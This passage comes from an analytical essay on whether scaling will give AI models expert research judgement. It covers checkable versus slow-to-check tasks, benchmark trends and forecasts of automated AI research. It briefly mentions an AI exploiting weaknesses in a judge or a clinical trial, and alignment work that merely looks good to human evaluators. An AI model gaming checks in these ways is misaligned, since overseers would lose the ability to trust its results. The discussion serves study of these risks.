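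The check cannot supply an idea that the model never has. Alpöge's guidance probably helped with this by starting the model in a promising setting, where each attempt was more likely to work. Claude's suggestion shows that a model can do more than try steps at random. Mathematicians' sense of which approach is promising is largely tacit, but models can practise it on problems where a program checks the outcome.

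The agents in the world-model project had no equivalent of Lean to show that their plan was unsuitable for Dreamer, and they learned that the experiment was worthless only after running it. Alpöge and Claude also didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving, because mathematicians had agreed for generations that theirs was important.

Lean also does not check whether a proof helps anyone understand why the theorem is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they still lack an explanation they can learn from and use on other problems.

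## Will scaling close the gap?

Claude helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, yet the best model tested on choosing between research proposals matched experts' preferences only 60% of the time. AI companies keep improving their models by scaling, which means adding computation, data or parameters, and many weaknesses have disappeared within a year or two. Whether scaling will also fix weak research judgement depends on how fast that judgement is improving as well as how good it is now.

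### What each kind of scaling could supply

| What grows | What it could supply | Where it runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: more text, parameters and computation while the model learns to predict text | Examples of expert work, including rare ones | Know-how and failures that nobody wrote down |
| Reinforcement learning: more practice with a reward | Feedback on the model's own attempts | Tasks with slow or disputed results |
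| Answering time: more computation for each question | Search through more ideas | Recognising the best idea |
| Deployment: more experience of real use | Contact with outcomes | Outcomes that arrive late or that users never report |

More pre-training should help with the know-how of small fields if somebody has written it down. Reinforcement learning can go beyond what people have written because the model learns from its own attempts, but something has to reward the good ones.

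Letting a model compute more while answering seems to improve its research judgement a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used computing time about 1.38 times as efficiently, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. Doing so also cost 53% more. At the recent rate of progress, waiting about six weeks for a better model would have brought a similar gain.

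Learning from deployment has the most to offer in principle, since real use produces outcomes that no benchmark contains. The customer-support company could tell within an hour or so whether an agent had solved a problem, but a law firm may wait years to find out whether it drafted a contract well. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that training models in advance like this is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves.

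### The case that the gap will close

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, makes the fullest case that existing methods will be enough. The writer Benjamin Todd thinks sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. His argument has five steps:

1. Checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods also work on tasks that are hard to check. They just take longer.
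2. Scores on such tasks are already rising fast.
3. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over to less checkable ones.
4. Models are therefore only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check tasks, and four more years of existing trends would probably make them superhuman at many of these.
5. More efficient learning algorithms could shorten the wait. Discovering them is probably a checkable task itself, so it could happen in as little as a year.

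*What AI agents change about work* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026), a slide deck for a July 2026 town hall, argues that AI can automate tasks that are measurable and have a feedback loop, while value remains in tasks that nobody can measure. It draws on an economics paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu.

The size of the lag in step 4 depends on both kinds of skill improving at similar rates. Suppose judgement is now where programming was two years ago, on some common scale, and both improve steadily. If they improve at the same rate, the lag stays at two years. If judgement improves half as fast, the lag grows by six months a year and doubles in four years. Judgement would still pass any fixed level, such as that of a human expert, but it would take longer. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they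 are probably still improving fast.

### What do the trends show?

Todd's evidence includes the tests of research judgement already described and a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers.

| Measure | Trend | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | Roughly linear rise since late 2024 | LMCA, its largest part, starts to reach its ceiling around August 2027 |
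| TasteVal, efficiency with computing time | Doubling every 3.0 months since December 2025 | 16 times higher after a year |
| TasteVal, final scores | Doubling every 14.6 months | About 1.8 times higher after a year |
| Harvey's legal benchmark | From 0% in March 2026 to about 16% in November | Too few results to say |

Cooper and colleagues see no sign that the index is flattening. Their estimate for LMCA, which tests how well models rate critiques, is rough. Todd extrapolates that models will match human experts on it in the first half of 2028. The index can't keep rising in a straight line for long, because models already answer nearly all of its decision-theory questions correctly.

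The two TasteVal trends differ greatly even though they come from the same runs. Suppose the best expert attempt reaches 80% of its final score after 10 hours, 90% after 20 and 100% after 40. A model that finishes at 80% has an efficiency multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. The multiplier is 0.5 for a model that finishes at 90% and 1 for one that finishes at 100%. It doubles twice while the final score rises by only a quarter, because progress is slow near the end of a run and a slightly better result takes much more computing time.

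This may also help explain why efficiency began to grow faster. Before December 2025 it doubled every 14.0 months, about as slowly as final scores. As models approached the experts' level, they may have reached the part of the experts' progress where small gains took many hours. The 3.0-month doubling (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months) therefore measures how quickly models are learning to save computing time, and greatly overstates how fast their results are improving.

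The version of TasteVal that hides the score gives the most direct evidence on whether hard-to-check tasks improve more slowly. Hiding the score roughly halved the efficiency of both models that attempted it, equivalent to losing three or four months of progress at the recent rate. But it did not shrink the newer model's lead. Opus 5 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about nine and a half times as efficient with it hidden. Two models and four tasks are not enough to establish a rate of improvement, and both models could still run experiments. Still, hiding the score lowered efficiency with no sign of slowing its growth, as we would expect from Todd's argument.

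On Harvey's benchmark, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd takes the March figure from a page for the benchmark's first version and the November figure from its current page, so the test may have changed. Counting only completed tasks can also make steady progress look like a jump. If a task has 30 independent requirements and a model meets each with probability 0.85, it completes the task less than 1% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.94, it completes the task 16% of the time.

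*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes this effect among 12 models, released over three years, that each tried to reproduce the same piece of research. An ability that had seemed to appear suddenly had in fact improved gradually, and finer measurement would have shown this years earlier. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that even a good check would have found nothing to score. Some tasks may therefore seem impossible to check partly because models are still too weak to make an attempt worth grading.

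Todd also cites market evidence. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. This growth is fast, but at these shares the average such book earns less than half as much as other books. Sales also reflect what buyers will accept, which an experienced editor may not consider good.

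### Do the tests cover the hard cases?

A test of judgement needs an answer key, so its designers tend to keep the cases on which experts agree. TASTE, for example, includes only pairs of proposals where a researcher clearly and confidently preferred one. Scores on such a test could rise because models improved on clear cases, even if their judgement on disputed ones stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting".

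Selecting clear cases doesn't explain why current models do badly on TASTE, because those cases should be the easiest. The selection matters more for predictions, because once models match experts on the clear cases, the test can't show whether they are still improving on the less clear ones.

A test that counts agreement with experts also can't show that a model has become better than the experts. Suppose experts are right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A perfect judge would agree with them 80% of the time, while a model that copied all their answers would agree 100% of the time but be right on only 80%. Any score above 80% would mean the model shared some of the experts' mistakes. Matching experts on LMCA in 2028 would therefore be impressive, but the trend could not show whether models would go on to exceed them.

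One answer is to score models by results, as TasteVal does. Opus 5.5's lead over the best expert attempts is visible because the scores came from experiments rather than expert judgement. Where nobody can run an experiment, a model could try to change the experts' minds. For about 50 of the arguments in LMCA, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven or eight hours in total on discussion. A model with better judgement might persuade such a group by pointing out something the group had missed. But a persuasive mistake might also convince them, so agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than a successful experiment.

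### Can developers buy feedback on slow outcomes?

Todd first argues that checkability is a matter of degree, treating a hard check as one that takes more time and effort. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to grouping all hard-to-check tasks together, which it compares to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader commenting on it expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks.

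The difference between expensive and slow checks is especially important for training. Suppose a model needs 100 rounds of practice, and in each round it makes many attempts, receives the results and adjusts. Running more attempts at once gives it more information per round but doesn't shorten the round.

| Check | Time for one result | Time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
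| Scoring a TasteVal submission | Up to about 10 minutes | Up to 17 hours |
| A run of the cancer-drug experiment | 3 weeks | Almost 6 years |
| Seeing whether a research project was worthwhile | 3 years | 300 years |

The problem in the upper rows can be solved with money. A complete TasteVal run by Opus 5.5 costs $282, so 100 rounds of 1,000 runs would cost about $28 million, which a large AI company could afford. The 100 rounds would take up to 500 days, because each run can last five days. No budget makes the last row practical. A learning algorithm that needed only five rounds would cut a six-year process to 15 weeks, but a 300-year process would still take 15 years. Todd's claim that the usual methods "just take longer" is therefore convincing for expensive checks but much less convincing for slow ones.

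Some tests are also too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* considers alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI system might produce work that looks good to human evaluators, but nobody could safely test that work by building a superintelligence.

There are three main ways to get feedback sooner, and each can help with some tasks.

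A developer could train a model on past outcomes. For example, it could show the model thousands of research proposals from 2010, ask which to fund and score its choices by what the projects had achieved by 2026. The model could then practise in hours on outcomes that took 16 years. The developer would have to train it only on text written before 2011, or it might remember which projects succeeded. There would also be no record of how the rejected proposals would have turned out, and the best choices in 2010 may be a poor guide to those in 2027.

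Simulation can replace a slow experiment when the simulator includes whatever affects the result. A simulation of the TEA laser's circuit diagram would not have revealed that a wire was too long, because the diagram did not show its length. A three-dimensional simulation of the whole apparatus might have revealed the fault, even though nobody suspected it. Simulated customers are less promising, because they can have only the preferences that someone already knows or guesses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat the slowness of clinical trials as a problem to work on and ask what prevents computer simulation from doing more of the testing.

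Forecasting is the third option. A model that could predict results accurately would not need to run every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with the scores of earlier experiments in the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. They compared the models' errors with the error from guessing that the score would stay the same, and with the unavoidable error from random variation. Models have removed about half of the avoidable error. If the trend continues, they will have removed 90% of it by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. This progress is useful but much slower than we would expect from the efficiency trend. A computer could also score these experiments within minutes, whereas forecasts of three-year projects would be harder to learn and to test.

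A slow, expensive check can also be wrong. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in which an AI system produces a cancer treatment that passes a large clinical trial, although no human understands how the system found it. The AI might have exploited a weakness in the trial, much as a trained model exploits a weak judge. Hullman argues that someone must be able to explain what a claim rests on, or nobody can help when the claim fails.

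### Can scaling supply knowledge that nobody recorded?

Collins and Thorne's objection, that specialists keep developing know-how they haven't written down, applies mainly to pre-training. Models that run their own experiments can discover some of this knowledge, as the first laser builders did. An automated laboratory could also keep better records than people do by saving every failed and abandoned run, which journals seldom publish. It could test a few discarded ideas to see which were rejected by mistake. More deployment would then produce data that published text lacks.

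This works best in fields such as machine learning, where an agent can run the whole experiment on a computer, and less well where the missing knowledge concerns people. An agent can't discover by itself which result a field's specialists privately distrust, though they might tell it if it joined their discussions.

Tacit knowledge may protect workers less than one would expect. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 tasks from US jobs on four properties, including how much tacit knowledge they need and how much data is available. Management, science and engineering occupations scored as most exposed to automation, and construction, maintenance and agriculture as least exposed. Better-paid work tended to score higher on tacit knowledge, but it was also more exposed. These are predictions from a theory, so they do not show that AI can already do such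 jobs.

### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Progress on checkable tasks has surprised even people who measure it. *METR Time Horizons* measures programming tasks by how long they take people, and reports that the length models can complete doubled about every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher admits to having expected too little progress in 2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, but only four reliably. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

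AI is now also speeding up its own development. METR, an evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

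Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the bottleneck analysis. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasoning about bottlenecks.

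METR measured the rate of progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its result doesn't show that judgement is also improving twice as fast. That depends on how well skills carry over, and training experiments on this have given mixed results. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models specifically to design experiments well. If so, the growth on TasteVal came from general improvement, which supports Todd's view. But TasteVal's tasks can also be scored quickly, so success there shows only that skills carry over from one checkable task to another. Opus 5 did well on those tasks but no better than chance on TASTE.

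Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected unambiguously. This is strong evidence that leading agents perform poorly on whole research projects, but one round of tests can't show a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which will show how quickly the papers improve. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar contrast from an early 2026 METR report, in which agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong where they could try many approaches and check progress easily.

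A widening gap is compatible with much of Todd's argument, because AI's judgement can fall further behind its programming and still eventually reach expert level. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with Todd mainly about whether judgement is only a couple of years behind.

Todd's last step, that better learning algorithms could arrive within a year, relies on AI research more than on judgement in other fields. Such algorithms are plausibly easy to test, since a developer can measure how many examples a model needs to learn a new game. It is less clear that models can find them by the methods that have worked so far. None of the TasteVal submissions introduced a component absent from the literature, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. An algorithm that learns a game quickly might also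 be no better at learning from results that take three years to arrive or that experts dispute.

### How long do forecasters expect it to take?

Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI could automate AI research. With the original settings, improving research taste alone was enough to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last in 51% of simulations. With their trend, that share rose to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Among other things, they assume that models' skill at choosing problems improves as fast as their skill at designing experiments. Much of the disagreement between Todd and his critics is about this assumption.

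Patel has moved closer to Todd's view. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Mathematics has the best checkers of any field, so this progress is good evidence about tasks with a reliable test. It supports a forecast about expert judgement in every field only if a great deal of skill carries over from mathematics.

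The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Even this longer forecast leaves a substantial chance of very fast progress.

Better measurements could narrow such disagreements, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Epoch AI proposes tracking the research work itself. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far AI has automated each one. A rating of 0 means that AI adds nothing, 3 means that it does large parts of the task under close human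 direction, and 5 means that it does the task with little or no human involvement. The list is especially detailed about decisions that need research taste, such as whether to apply a promising training method at a larger scale.

Repeating the ratings would show whether AI was taking over these decisions or only the work around them. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) already thought that AI could take over engineering more easily than generating ideas. If ratings for choosing experiments rose as fast as those for writing code, Todd's expectation of a short lag would look much stronger. If ratings for choosing experiments stayed at 1 or 2 while most others reached 5, people's judgement would increasingly limit the pace of research. The ratings are subjective for now, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of what human researchers do could miss progress entirely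 if AI does research differently.
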